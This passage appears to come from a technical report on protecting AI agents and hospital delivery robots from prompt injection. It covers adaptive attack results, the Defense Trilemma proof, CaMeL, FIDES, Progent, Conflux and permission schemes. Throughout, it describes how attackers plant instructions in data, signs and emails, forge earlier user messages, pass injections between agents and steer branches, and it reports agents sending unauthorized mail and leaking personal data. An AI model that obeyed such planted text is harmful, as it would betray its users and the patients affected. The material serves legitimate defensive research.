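| Graphical interface | 200 | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios |
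| Browser | 10 | 2.64% of attempts, 10 of 110 scenarios | 0% of attempts, 0 of 110 scenarios |

The two coding rows use the same model and scenarios. The only difference is that Gray Swan had trained the attacker in one of them for longer and on more varied attacks. The change was larger for Opus 5, where the share of successful attempts without safeguards rose from 2.68% to 90.93%. A low injection rate therefore depends as much on the attacker as on the model. The browser attackers had developed their injections against Claude Opus 4.7, so the zero in the last row doesn't show how well the safeguards would work against attackers who had studied them.

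In the coding tests, one safeguard also undermined another. When a classifier flags a request as possible hacking, it passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack by the stronger coding attacker came through that older model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success. This is encouraging for Fable 5.1, but the classifier had already diverted the requests that looked most like hacking, so the two groups aren't strictly comparable. A hospital that installs a backup planner should test it as thoroughly as the main one.

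VentureBeat reported figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026. In one coding setting, the model resisted all 200 attempts. In a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% after 200 attempts. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%. For Fable 5.1, it was 14%, or two scenarios out of 14. The tests may have changed between the cards, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large improvement. Anthropic has since released a successor to Fable 5.1 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

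### The Defense Trilemma

Engineers might hope to close the remaining gap with a better filter. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, proved that one type of filter can't close it completely. They consider a wrapper D, a program that rewrites each prompt x into D(x) before the model reads it. A score f(x) measures how far the model's behaviour on prompt x departs from what is acceptable, and a prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold τ. The theorem concerns four properties:

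- **Connectedness.** The space of prompts is in one piece and contains both safe and unsafe prompts, so there is no gap separating the two groups.
- **Continuity.** A tiny change to a prompt makes only a tiny change to its score and to the wrapper's rewrite.
- **Utility preservation.** The wrapper leaves safe prompts alone, so D(x) = x whenever f(x) < τ.
- **Completeness.** Everything that leaves the wrapper is safe, so f(D(x)) < τ for every x.

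If the space of prompts has the first property, no wrapper can have all of the last three. Because there is no gap, safe prompts come arbitrarily close to some prompt z that scores exactly τ. The wrapper returns every safe prompt unchanged, so by continuity it must also return z unchanged. Then f(D(z)) = f(z) = τ, which is not below τ, so the wrapper is incomplete. Bhatt and colleagues checked the theory in the proof language Lean.

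One borderline prompt is hardly a disaster, so they go further. Suppose that the score changes by at most L per unit of distance between prompts, and that the wrapper stretches distances by at most a factor K. Then

f(D(x)) ≥ τ − L·K·distance(x, z)

which means that the wrapper can't push prompts near z far below the threshold. Some prompts can even remain unsafe. The wrapper moves a prompt x by at most (K + 1)·distance(x, z). If ℓ is the fastest rate at which the score changes along the wrapper's own rewrites, the wrapper lowers the score by at most ℓ(K + 1)·distance(x, z). Any prompt that starts further above τ than that stays above it.

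Whether such prompts exist has to be tested. There are none if ℓ equals L, meaning the score changes as fast along the rewrites as in any other direction. Bhatt and colleagues report finding the steepness such prompts require in two of the three models they tested.

The theorem does not cover many defences. A classifier that blocks prompts outright is discontinuous, because a small change in wording can flip its decision from "pass" to "block". Training changes the model and so alters f. Output filters, human review and architecture changes also fall outside the definition of D. Of the methods described above, paraphrasing is closest to the theorem's wrapper, but it also rewrites harmless text, so the theorem applies only if the rewrites barely change the scores of safe prompts.

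Real prompts are also sequences of discrete tokens, which puts the connectedness premise in doubt. Bhatt and colleagues respond with a version for finite sets of prompts, where a complete wrapper must turn at least two prompts into the same one and so lose information. A hospital could accept that loss if the wrapper replaced every malicious note with the same blank line. The mathematics therefore gives little reason to give up on classifiers, though the adaptive tests do give reason not to rely on them.

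### What a partial defence is worth

Many defences in computing are worth installing even though few offer a guarantee. Nasr and colleagues themselves say classifiers are useful for stopping unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Anthropic adds that real attackers usually have no test scenarios to practise on and can't make 200 attempts unnoticed, because each failure raises the chance of detection. Paraphrasing a document takes Pai one or two seconds and costs less than a cent, which is worthwhile because it removes more than half of the successful attacks.

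The value of such a reduction depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. In the stronger coding test, Anthropic's probes cut the share of attempts that succeeded by more than three quarters, but the number of scenarios in which the attacker eventually succeeded fell only from 38 to 36 out of 40. The probes would help a lot against a visitor who holds up one sign, but hardly at all against an intruder who can edit stock records all night, unless somebody noticed the failures. An input filter is therefore more useful if it reports what it blocks and the hospital suspends an account after a few suspicious entries.

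An attacker can also reach many targets with one injection. Anthropic observes that one malicious email can go to a thousand inboxes, and a note in a shared stock database could likewise reach every robot on the site. If the robots run the same planner behind the same filter, an injection that gets past one will probably get past many others, so many robots could fail at once even if the average success rate of attacks is low.

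## Keeping instructions apart from data

Filters and training leave outside text in the planner's input and try to weaken its influence. Another approach keeps that text away from the planner entirely, so that no wording can change which steps the planner chooses. It depends on the distinction in programming between control flow and data flow. Control flow is the choice and order of steps, such as looking up a shelf, calling the lift and picking up two bags. Data flow is the movement of values into and between those steps, such as a shelf number that passes from the stock database to the navigation software.

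A stock record should affect only the data flow, but if the planner reads the record, a note in it can add a step that nobody requested. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines control-flow integrity, which rules this out. An agent has this property if trusted information, such as the user's request, fixes every path the agent can take, though outside data can still determine which one it follows.

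### Two models with different powers

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing an agent between two language models. A privileged model receives the user's request, chooses the steps and calls tools, but never reads outside text. A quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answers under names such as "summary 1", and the privileged model can pass a name to a tool without seeing the contents.

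Even when an injection can't change which actions an assistant takes, it can still corrupt the data those actions use. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at a meeting. Someone who can edit the meeting notes can't make the assistant delete files, but may be able to change which document it sends. In 2025 Willison welcomed CaMeL, a design from Google and ETH Zurich, partly because it built on the dual-model pattern and addressed a flaw in it.

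### CaMeL on the ward

CaMeL adds a record of where each value came from and who may see it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's steps, which a hospital delivery can illustrate.

A nurse asks the robot to deliver the item named in the ward's latest message to the room given there. The planner receives this request and a description of the tools, but not the message. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which might look like this:

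```
message = get_latest_message("Ward 6")
order = extract(message, fields=["item", "room"])
fetch(order.item)
deliver(order.item, order.room)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It retrieves the message, stores it where the planner can't read it, and gives it to the quarantined model, which fills in the two fields. The interpreter tags each field with its sources (where it came from) and its readers (who may see it), and anything the program computes from a field inherits the tags. Before every tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that inspects the call, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

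Suppose the message contains a visitor's instruction for the robot to send the patient list to an outside address. This attack is impossible because the planner never reads the instruction, the quarantined model can't send anything, and no line of the program sends a patient list. CaMeL removes the cause of the attack, so rewording the instruction doesn't help, even if the visitor knows the whole design.

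Keeping instructions apart from data does not protect a robot from false data. If a visitor changes a room number from 614 to 641, the program still runs exactly as the planner wrote it, and the robot takes the item to the wrong patient. The interpreter handles the destination like any other value, although in a hospital it determines where a heavy machine goes and who receives a drug.

A policy on the "deliver" step could catch the change by requiring the room number to come from the nurse's request or from a message that the messaging service has authenticated as written by ward staff. The visitor's edit would fail this check. A stronger policy would also compare the room with the patient's admission record, because an intruder with a stolen staff login would pass the first check. A policy that accepted room numbers only from the nurse's request would always block this delivery, because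 the nurse relied on the message for the number.

CaMeL also trusts the user's channel completely, so the separation achieves nothing if the robot takes a visitor's remark for the nurse's request.

### Labels in FIDES

FIDES, a design from Microsoft, doesn't require a complete program in advance. Its planner chooses one step at a time, as an ordinary agent does, and labels restrict what it may do next. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists the people who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, x and y, the labels combine too:

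x with y is trusted only if x and y are both trusted

readers(x with y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If nurses and pharmacists may read an order, and nurses and doctors may read a patient's record, then only nurses may read a note based on both.

Two basic policies use these labels. The first allows a consequential action, such as opening a door, only if both the choice of action and its arguments are based on trusted data. The second allows information to be sent through a channel only if everyone on that channel is permitted to read it. A designer can relax the first policy for particular arguments, for example by requiring a trusted recipient for a message but allowing untrusted data in its text.

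If the planner read one untrusted record, everything it did afterwards would count as untrusted, and the policy would block most useful actions. FIDES therefore hides untrusted fields in named variables and passes the rest to the planner. If the planner needs information from a hidden field, it can query a quarantined model, which answers in a fixed form such as yes or no. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy could accept a yes-or-no answer, because a single bit is unlikely to carry an injection. This restriction helps protect a robot from injected commands, but untrusted data could still produce a false answer to a question such as "Is the corridor clear?"

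Labels can also protect privacy. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) introduces FlowSeal, which checks labels whenever an agent writes or shares something. Against one attack, FlowSeal cut the share of sensitive items leaked from 52.2% to 0.5%, although prompt injection was outside its scope.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo contains 97 legitimate tasks in four simulated settings: office work, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. It also has 35 attacker goals, which it plants as injections in tool results. Each test pairs a legitimate task with an attacker goal from the same setting, then records whether the agent completed the task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal.

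*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for the agent without a defence, and that no injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL also used almost three times as many tokens. Its threat model excludes injections that only alter text for a person to read, such as a misleading summary. CaMeL's designers showed that private information can leak indirectly, for example when an attacker triggers an error and learns something from it.

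Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o. With the policies switched off, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the policies on, none succeeded against either, so the benefit of FIDES is how much legitimate work the agent can still do. The table shows benign task success without an attack.

| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
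| Ordinary agent, policies off | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, policies on | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, policies on | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
| Share of tasks whose steps depend on what a tool returns | 5.0% | 10.0% | 43.8% | 42.9% |

FIDES's performance dropped most in banking and Slack, where the right steps often depend on outside data. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which FIDES blocks by design. In travel, performance dropped mainly because GPT-4o handled the hidden variables badly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%.

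### Checking the program before it runs

CaMeL applies a policy only when a tool call is about to happen, so a delivery robot might collect a drug and ride down six floors before a policy blocked the handover. CaMeLoT, an extension from September 2026, checks the whole program before it runs. It maps every point that execution can reach and marks where untrusted data may enter a tool call. Software called a model checker then searches every path through the map for a broken rule. If it finds one, the planner receives that path and rewrites the program.

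Rules can then cover a whole sequence of steps. A hospital could require a pharmacist to confirm before the robot collects a drug, and require the robot to eventually deliver or return everything it collects. The second requirement is hard to express as a check on a single call, because the robot violates it by failing to do something.

CaMeLoT could reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies. The other six depend on facts known only during execution, such as who can read a shared file. Nikolaou and colleagues ran both systems on AgentDojo with Claude Haiku 4.5. In 22 of the 97 tasks, the program failed to do what the user wanted under either system. The two systems agreed on whether to allow the program in 59 of the other 75 tasks. These runs contained no injections, so they don't measure resistance to attack. In a simulated security team, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans and a simplified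 CaMeL caught one. That gap was expected, because the researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL's policies can't naturally express.

### When one agent instructs another

A delivery robot may pass part of its work to another agent, such as a pharmacy's assistant. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed in October 2026 that giving each agent its own CaMeL doesn't protect the group. In their demonstration, one agent retrieved details of job applicants from a database, a coordinating agent had them summarized, and a third agent sent the summary to a colleague. An injection in the database didn't change the first two agents' programs. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the third agent, whose planner treated the whole request as coming from its user. The third agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address as a result.

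Multi-CaMeL gives agents two channels, one for instructions and one for values that the receiving planner can't read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the values carry tags that identify their source.

The researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacked tasks on each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of tasks with no CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that got past the separate CaMeLs had crossed from one agent to another, as in the demonstration. However, the attacks were fixed in advance, and none succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence, so the zero for multi-CaMeL is weak evidence that it would stop a determined attacker. The researchers also switched off all policies, so they tested protection of the control flow but not of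 the values.

Task completion fell more than CaMeL's original AgentDojo figures would suggest. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, separate CaMeLs lowered it by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points for the strongest two. Most failures occurred because the agent committed to a program before a tool's result showed that another step was needed, which would happen constantly to a robot in a hospital corridor.

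The guarantee also depends on the interpreter. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their interpreter, like CaMeL's, can leave a value tagged as trusted when an untrusted condition determined it. An attacker who found such a case might get outside data into the instruction channel.

### An adaptive test of a related defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, adaptive attacks broke most of the filters and trained models tested. Narisetty and colleagues pointed out in June 2026 that developers had also tested defences outside the model mainly on fixed attacks. They ran an adaptive attack on one such defence, Progent, which checks each tool call against written permissions. Progent lets a language model update those permissions during a task, and the attack tried to pass off a malicious call as a routine, approved step.

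The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. Averaged over three AgentDojo settings, the standard attack succeeded in 25.8% of attacked tasks without Progent and 4.2% with it. The adaptive attack succeeded in 2.6%. Under the standard attack, Progent also cut the share of user tasks the agent completed from 45.2% to 27.1%.

An adaptive attack that does worse than the standard one was probably a poor attack. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the milder wording made the agent less likely to comply. They wrote only one attack by hand, and in one of the three settings no attack worked even without a defence. They also work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on this approach. Their test gives some support to Progent, but they didn't attack CaMeL or FIDES. A serious test of CaMeL would have to target the values, the policies and the interpreter, because an injection can't reach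 the planner however it is worded.

### Two signs in a corridor

On its way to room 614, the robot's camera picks up two signs, "Wet floor" and "Bring the drugs here". The robot should change its route to avoid the wet floor but should not act on the second sign, although both are text in the scene.

A robot that delivers drugs needs a rule about which of its decisions a sign may affect, because grammar can't separate instructions from data. "No entry" is a command the robot should obey, while "Room 614 has moved to the east wing" is a statement that could send a drug to the wrong place. A sensible rule would let signs change the robot's route but never its destination or load.

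A program in CaMeL's style can enforce this rule. The planner writes the possible detours into the program before the robot sets off. A quarantined vision model then assigns each sign to a category from a fixed list, such as "wet floor", "no entry", "lift out of order" or "other". "Bring the drugs here" belongs under "other", which has no effect. No category changes the destination, so if the vision model misclassifies the sign, the robot only makes an unnecessary detour.

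A false "Wet floor" sign can still redirect the robot, because control-flow integrity allows outside data to select among paths that the program already contains. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. Someone with enough signs could send the robot a long way round or leave it with no permitted route.

The list will also be incomplete. A sign reading "Oxygen leak, keep motors out" would fall under "other", so the robot would drive on. The designer could make the robot stop and call for help at any sign it doesn't recognize, but then a sign reading "Bring the drugs here" would also stop it.

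### Will agents always fall for prompt injection?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that every autonomous agent faces a trade-off of this kind. Their argument would apply even to an agent that reasoned perfectly, because it is based on the agent lacking evidence, whereas David C's case that prompt injection may never be fully fixable is based on how language models process text.

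They assume that useful agents must sometimes act on outside claims. For example, someone might email a request for a travel refund and say that the department head has approved it. An agent that ignores such statements will refuse refunds that really were approved. They add that an attacker can always invent a claim that would justify the action if true, and that the agent can't check every claim before it has to decide.

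Now take two situations that look identical to the agent. In one the action is right, and in the other an attacker has made it look right. The agent has the same information in both, so it acts with the same probability p in both:

chance of carrying out the attack + chance of blocking the legitimate request = p + (1 − p) = 1

At least one of the two chances must therefore be a half or more. Better reasoning can't reduce their sum, because the agent has no information that distinguishes the two cases.

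Experiments show how easily current models accept a false context. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as an email assistant whose user had not authorized it to send anything. An attacking model revised its emails after each failure and got the assistant to send a message in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. Most often, it forged an earlier message from the user. In a related test, Meta SecAlign, which was trained against injections, sent unauthorized replies to 88.2% of emails that claimed false authority, compared with 54.0% for the model it was built from.

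The premise about outside claims is true of only some tasks. Costa and colleagues found that the right steps depended on tool results in 43.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks but only 5% of its office tasks. A hospital can limit its robot to tasks with a fixed sequence of steps and a few values to fill in, though the robot will then be less useful.

Attackers can invent any story, but a policy doesn't have to consider it. If the drug store opens only with a pharmacist's digital signature, describing an emergency won't open it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian would answer that this rule also blocks access in a real emergency when no pharmacist can sign. That is a drawback, but hospitals already accept similar rules for human porters.

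The argument depends most on its premise about unverifiable claims, which is also its weakest. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that further verification can remove indistinguishable situations, and that their theorem doesn't prove such situations exist in every deployment. They expect some to remain because attackers can invent endless contexts while each check covers only a few. But a delivery robot has a limited number of dangerous actions, and its designers need to verify only the facts each one depends on. In the email experiment, a search of the user's sent messages would probably have exposed the most common forgery.

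The sum also weights both errors equally, which a hospital has no reason to do. The hospital can set p close to zero for releasing a drug and accept some delays. The robot can also ask a nurse when it lacks evidence. However, Costa and colleagues warn that people tire of frequent requests, and a nurse who has tired of them may approve a false one.

A robot that acts on a forged approval has accepted a false fact, which is different from obeying text it should have treated as data. The argument is a good reason to expect that people will always be able to defraud agents, as they can defraud human staff. It is a much weaker reason to think that outside text will always be able to determine an agent's steps, since CaMeL already prevents that.

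### From software agents to robots

The AgentDojo tests of CaMeL and FIDES, and the later tests of their extensions, all used software agents, so they do not measure how well the separation works on a moving robot.

A planner-based robot looks like a reasonable candidate. Its ready-made skills can serve as tools, its plan can be a program, and its vision software can take the quarantined role. But when something unexpected happens, such as a lift breaking down, the planner has to write a new program. If it uses the camera image to do so, any text in the image can influence the new steps. A designer could instead send the planner short facts from a fixed list, such as "lift 2 out of service", but the robot could not then plan around anything missing from the list.

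Separating instructions from data is much harder in a vision-language-action (VLA) model. Because the model has no separate plan, the designer can't set the control flow before the robot looks at the scene. The designer can't hide the image from the model either, because the arm needs it to find the bag.

Labels fail for a related reason. In FIDES, a model's output inherits the labels of everything the model has read. Anyone who enters the room can place something in front of the camera, so the image is untrusted and so is every movement based on it. A policy that required trusted data for physical actions would therefore stop the arm. Trusting all images would let the arm move, but it would also allow movements that respond to words on a poster behind the bag, because the labels don't distinguish these from movements that respond to the bag's position.

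A designer can still limit what the VLA controls. If a planner's program calls the VLA only for a single step, such as picking up the bag on shelf 4, text on a poster can't make the robot go to another floor or unlock a door. Software could also blur text in the image before the VLA receives it, though this would hide the label on the bag as well. During that step, the poster's text could still change how the arm moves, and only a separate check on the movement could prevent this.

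## Limiting what an agent has authority to do

Even if a hospital keeps outside text away from its planner, a robot can still act on a false room number. The harm this causes depends on what the robot has permission to do. The usual principle is least privilege, which gives each part of a system only the permissions its current task needs.

### The confused deputy

This problem existed long before AI agents. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write files there. That directory also held the company's billing records. When a customer named the billing file for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote it.

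The compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence to write in the directory, and could not state which one it was using. Hardy therefore called it a confused deputy. Blocking the billing file's name would not have helped for long, because the directory held other sensitive files. Hardy's remedy was a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorizes a program to write to it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not give it one for the billing file without having the right to change that file.

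A delivery robot acts on behalf of many people, some of whom have less access than it does. For example, a visitor who can't open the basement store can use the robot's access to it by deceiving the robot.

### Who asks, and what the robot may do for them

Authentication establishes who is making a request, authorization determines what that person may cause to happen, and delegation determines what the robot may do on that person's behalf. For example, a nurse's badge might authenticate the nurse, and the hospital might authorize nurses to order supplies, read patient records and open the drug cupboard. If a nurse asks the robot for saline, the request should delegate only the authority to order supplies.

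If a robot logs in with a nurse's full account, anyone who deceives the robot can do everything that account allows. Letting the model choose its own permissions doesn't solve this, because models judge poorly how much access they need. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites research in which coding agents often left out necessary permissions and included unnecessary ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to tie permissions to the current task rather than to an agent's lasting identity.

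One way to do this is with a credential that expires. *AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a signed token that names one agent, one action and one resource, with an expiry time and a maximum number of calls. Before each call, ordinary software checks the token and confirms that nobody has revoked it. An agent can pass a token on, but only for the same action and resource, and only if

b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d

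where b is the number of calls allowed, e is the expiry time, d is how many more times agents may pass the token on, and the dashes mark the new token. If the delivery robot asks a scheduling agent to call the lift, that agent can't receive more access than the robot had, and the chain has to end.

### Progent's rules for tool calls

Tokens suit permissions that someone can specify in advance. Progent, which the previous section mentioned for its adaptive test, has a language model write the permissions for each task and ordinary software enforce them. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The list calls for a summary of recent emails, which the agent should post to the user's own Slack account, also named "alice". Simplified, the policy becomes:

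```
allow search_emails  when sender = "alice@gmail.com"
                     and subject = "TODOs for the week"
allow read_emails    when recent = 20
allow get_slack_info
allow send_slack_msg when to = "alice"
```

Progent blocks any tool call that matches no rule. If one of the 20 emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger and the agent tries to follow it, Progent blocks the call because no rule covers sending email.

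The first version of this policy allowed only the search, because nobody knew yet what the list would require. The model therefore has to update the policy after reading outside text, which gives an attacker a chance to influence it. Progent compares the old policy P with the proposed policy P′ and accepts the change automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

where A(P) is the set of calls that P allows. A logic solver makes the comparison, so persuasive wording has no effect on it. Any change that adds a call needs approval.

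On AgentDojo, Progent cut the share of attacked tasks in which the injection succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another set of simulated agent tasks, it cut the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. Both tests simulated a careless user who approved every expansion, so the low rates depended on the judgement of the model that wrote the policies, and the solver's guarantee contributed nothing. On AgentDojo, the first policy alone, with no updates, reduced the rate to 2.5%. When a security-conscious person reviewed the policies, no attack succeeded.

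Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the task's permissions, such as one that makes a shopping agent prefer the attacker's product. Similarly, an attack could make a robot bring the wrong bag from a shelf it is allowed to use.

### Counting everyone who influenced an action

Progent's permissions depend on the task. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, published in November, base them on people. Conflux allows an action only if everyone whose information influenced it has permission to perform it:

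permitted(X) = the actions that every person in X may perform

An agent can be restricted to actions that everyone whose input it uses is allowed to perform. Using another person's input can then never expand what the agent may do. Suppose Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with the status given in Ben's report. The update goes ahead only if both Ava and Ben may change customer records. Nobody has to decide whether Ben's report contains an injection, because Ben's text can't cause an action that Ben isn't allowed to perform.

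Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that this prevents an attacker from using an agent's authority, under five assumptions. Every action must pass through the check, the software must apply the rule correctly, the software must recheck permissions at the moment of action, the set of people must be known and not empty, and the records must include every influence. Complete records are the hardest of these to achieve. For example, a compromised message server could hold back a nurse's cancellation and deliver only the original order. The record would list the nurse as the author and omit the server.

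Tests of the rule used symbolic cases without a language model. Checking only the requester's permissions let through all 48 vulnerable cases. Checking the permissions of everyone who might have written an input stopped all 48, but also refused 35 of 208 legitimate tasks. Checking only the permissions of authenticated contributors stopped all 48 and refused no legitimate tasks.

In a hospital using Conflux, every nurse who requests saline would need permission to open the basement store, because the request influences whether the robot opens it. Delegation could solve this, but Conflux doesn't yet support it in operation. Conflux also blocks an action if any input has an unknown author, so camera images would stop the robot, as they would under FIDES's labels.

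### Safe but unauthorized

A robot needs a finer rule, like the earlier one that let signs change its route but not its destination. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) enforces such a rule with a signed mission. In the paper's example, the mission sends a hospital robot to Nurse Station 101 with a package before 14:30. The robot then sees a printed notice saying that the station has closed and that deliveries should go to Station 103. A collision check would approve the trip to 103 because the route is clear and the speed is safe. AuthGuard-R refuses it because the new destination did not come from an authenticated operator.

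In 240 trials with two language models, the planner followed an injected change 109 times, and AuthGuard-R rejected all 109 resulting actions. A correct comparison with a signed mission should reject every such action, so the more informative result is how often the check was necessary. Chepuri and Srivastava have not yet connected the system to a robot or simulator.

In the excavator study *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion*, Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between safe and authorized movement more directly. They sent 552 attack cases to the software that releases movements. In 48 of these cases, no unauthorized movement was possible, regardless of the check used.

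| Check | Unauthorized movements released |
|---|---|
| None | 504 |
| Whether the machine can physically make the movement | 504 |
| Whether the movement fits the operator's mission | 240 |
| Full check at approval, but only the permission's validity at release | 120 |
| Full check at approval and again at release | 0 |

The physical check alone stopped nothing. The full system issues a permission that works once, expires, and covers one exact movement, so an attacker can't substitute a different one after approval. It also checks every 10 milliseconds whether the operator has withdrawn permission. When the operator closed a dump site during unloading, the simulated excavator dropped at most 0.33 cubic metres there, compared with 1.23 without this supervision. A heavy machine can't stop instantly, so it also needs a safe way to stop when its permission is withdrawn.

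### Narrow skills

Permission to use an arm is too broad for a robot, because the same arm can lift a bag or strike a patient. Designers can instead build limits into each skill. *Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them* (2026) proposes a grasping skill that cuts off excessive torque even if the cloud model is unreachable, and a drone patrol skill with speed limits and forbidden areas.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put part of this into practice with Thea, a system they ran on three robots and describe in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*. The model chooses among skills, but before the robot's base moves, separate software takes a new distance reading and shortens the movement to fit the free space. The model can't skip this step. Wang and colleagues say force limits and safety around people remain open problems.

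### A policy for one delivery

For the nurse's two bags of saline, a least-privilege policy might look like this (the numbers are illustrative):

| Part of the robot | Permission |
|---|---|
| Stock database | Read the saline record, with no edits |
| Lift | Travel between the basement and the sixth floor |
| Wheels | Use public corridors on those floors, the store and the ward's delivery counter, at up to 1 metre per second |
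| Doors | Open the basement store once |
| Arm | Pick up two bags with a saline barcode, below a set grip force, and release them only on the delivery counter |
| Messages | Send one standard notice to the nurse who asked |
| Everything else, including patient records | None |
| Duration | 40 minutes, or until the nurse cancels |

The hospital's pharmacy could write this once as a template, and the authenticated request would supply the item, quantity and ward. The robot should never need permission to stop or call for help. It should also keep permission to move to a parking bay after the policy expires, or the expiry could leave it stuck in a lift doorway.

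Under this policy, a false shelf number wastes time, but the barcode check stops the robot from taking the wrong product. Someone could still make the robot take the wrong bag by putting saline labels on other bags. The policy removes the robot's excess authority, one of the five causes described earlier, but it does not verify the information the robot acts on.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers developers a quick test of an agent's design. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

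- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs to process untrusted input, access private data, and take actions such as sending messages should not run without a person's approval or another reliable check. Meta gives the example of an email assistant that receives a spam message with instructions to forward the user's inbox to an attacker. The theft fails if the assistant reads only mail from trusted senders, has no access to the real inbox, or can send mail only to approved recipients.

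The delivery robot has all three properties almost by design. It needs untrusted input, because a robot that ignored its surroundings would run into people. It could carry an order number instead of a patient's name, but its camera would still record patients and it would still have access to the store. It also has to act in order to make deliveries. The hospital can only weaken each property, by passing the planner a few fixed categories of sign, removing names, and restricting actions with a policy like the one above. Under Meta's rule, that policy would have to serve as the "reliable check", or a person would have to supervise every delivery.

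The rule is also too lenient for some robots. A floor-cleaning robot that reads signs and moves but holds no private data passes because it has only two of the properties, yet it can still injure someone. Meta designed the rule for software, where an agent with no access to anything sensitive can do little damage. A hospital should therefore count a robot's motors as a sensitive system. Meta also says the rule supplements least privilege and doesn't replace it.

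### Asking a person first

Approval works best for rare, irreversible steps that leave time to think, such as releasing a controlled drug. It works badly when requests are frequent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

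The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a nurse would. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because the article promotes a classifier that replaces the prompts and that blocked 89% of the same commands. But neither fact easily explains the decline during a session, whereas approval fatigue would produce it.

People seem to pay more attention to whole plans than to individual requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people read the plans. A hospital could show the nurse one summary of the item, route and destination before the robot leaves, and interrupt again only for an unusual step. The summary should come from the signed mission and the actual commands, because a deceived planner may also describe its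 plan wrongly.

Robots move too quickly for a person to approve each movement. The excavator's software checks its permission 100 times a second, and a robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model may change course several times before a nurse finishes reading an approval prompt. A person can set limits beforehand and press a stop button, but software has to enforce the limits while the robot is moving.

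### What tight permissions cost

Restricting a robot's permissions can make it fail at ordinary work. How often this happens varies widely, and much of the variation comes from how precisely the permissions fit the task. *SkillScope* (2026) restricted software agents' skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts. The number of skills that exceeded their task's needs fell from 95 to 13, and the agents still completed all 249 legitimate tasks. The excavator system admitted all 120 legitimate requests. A version that required the machine to be in exactly the approved position was just as secure but refused 24 of those requests because the machine had drifted by 4 millimetres.

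Shi and colleagues found that Progent caused little or no loss of success on benign tasks across several models. But in a test by Narisetty and colleagues, a small model under attack completed far fewer tasks with Progent than without it, possibly because weaker models cope less well when Progent refuses a tool call.

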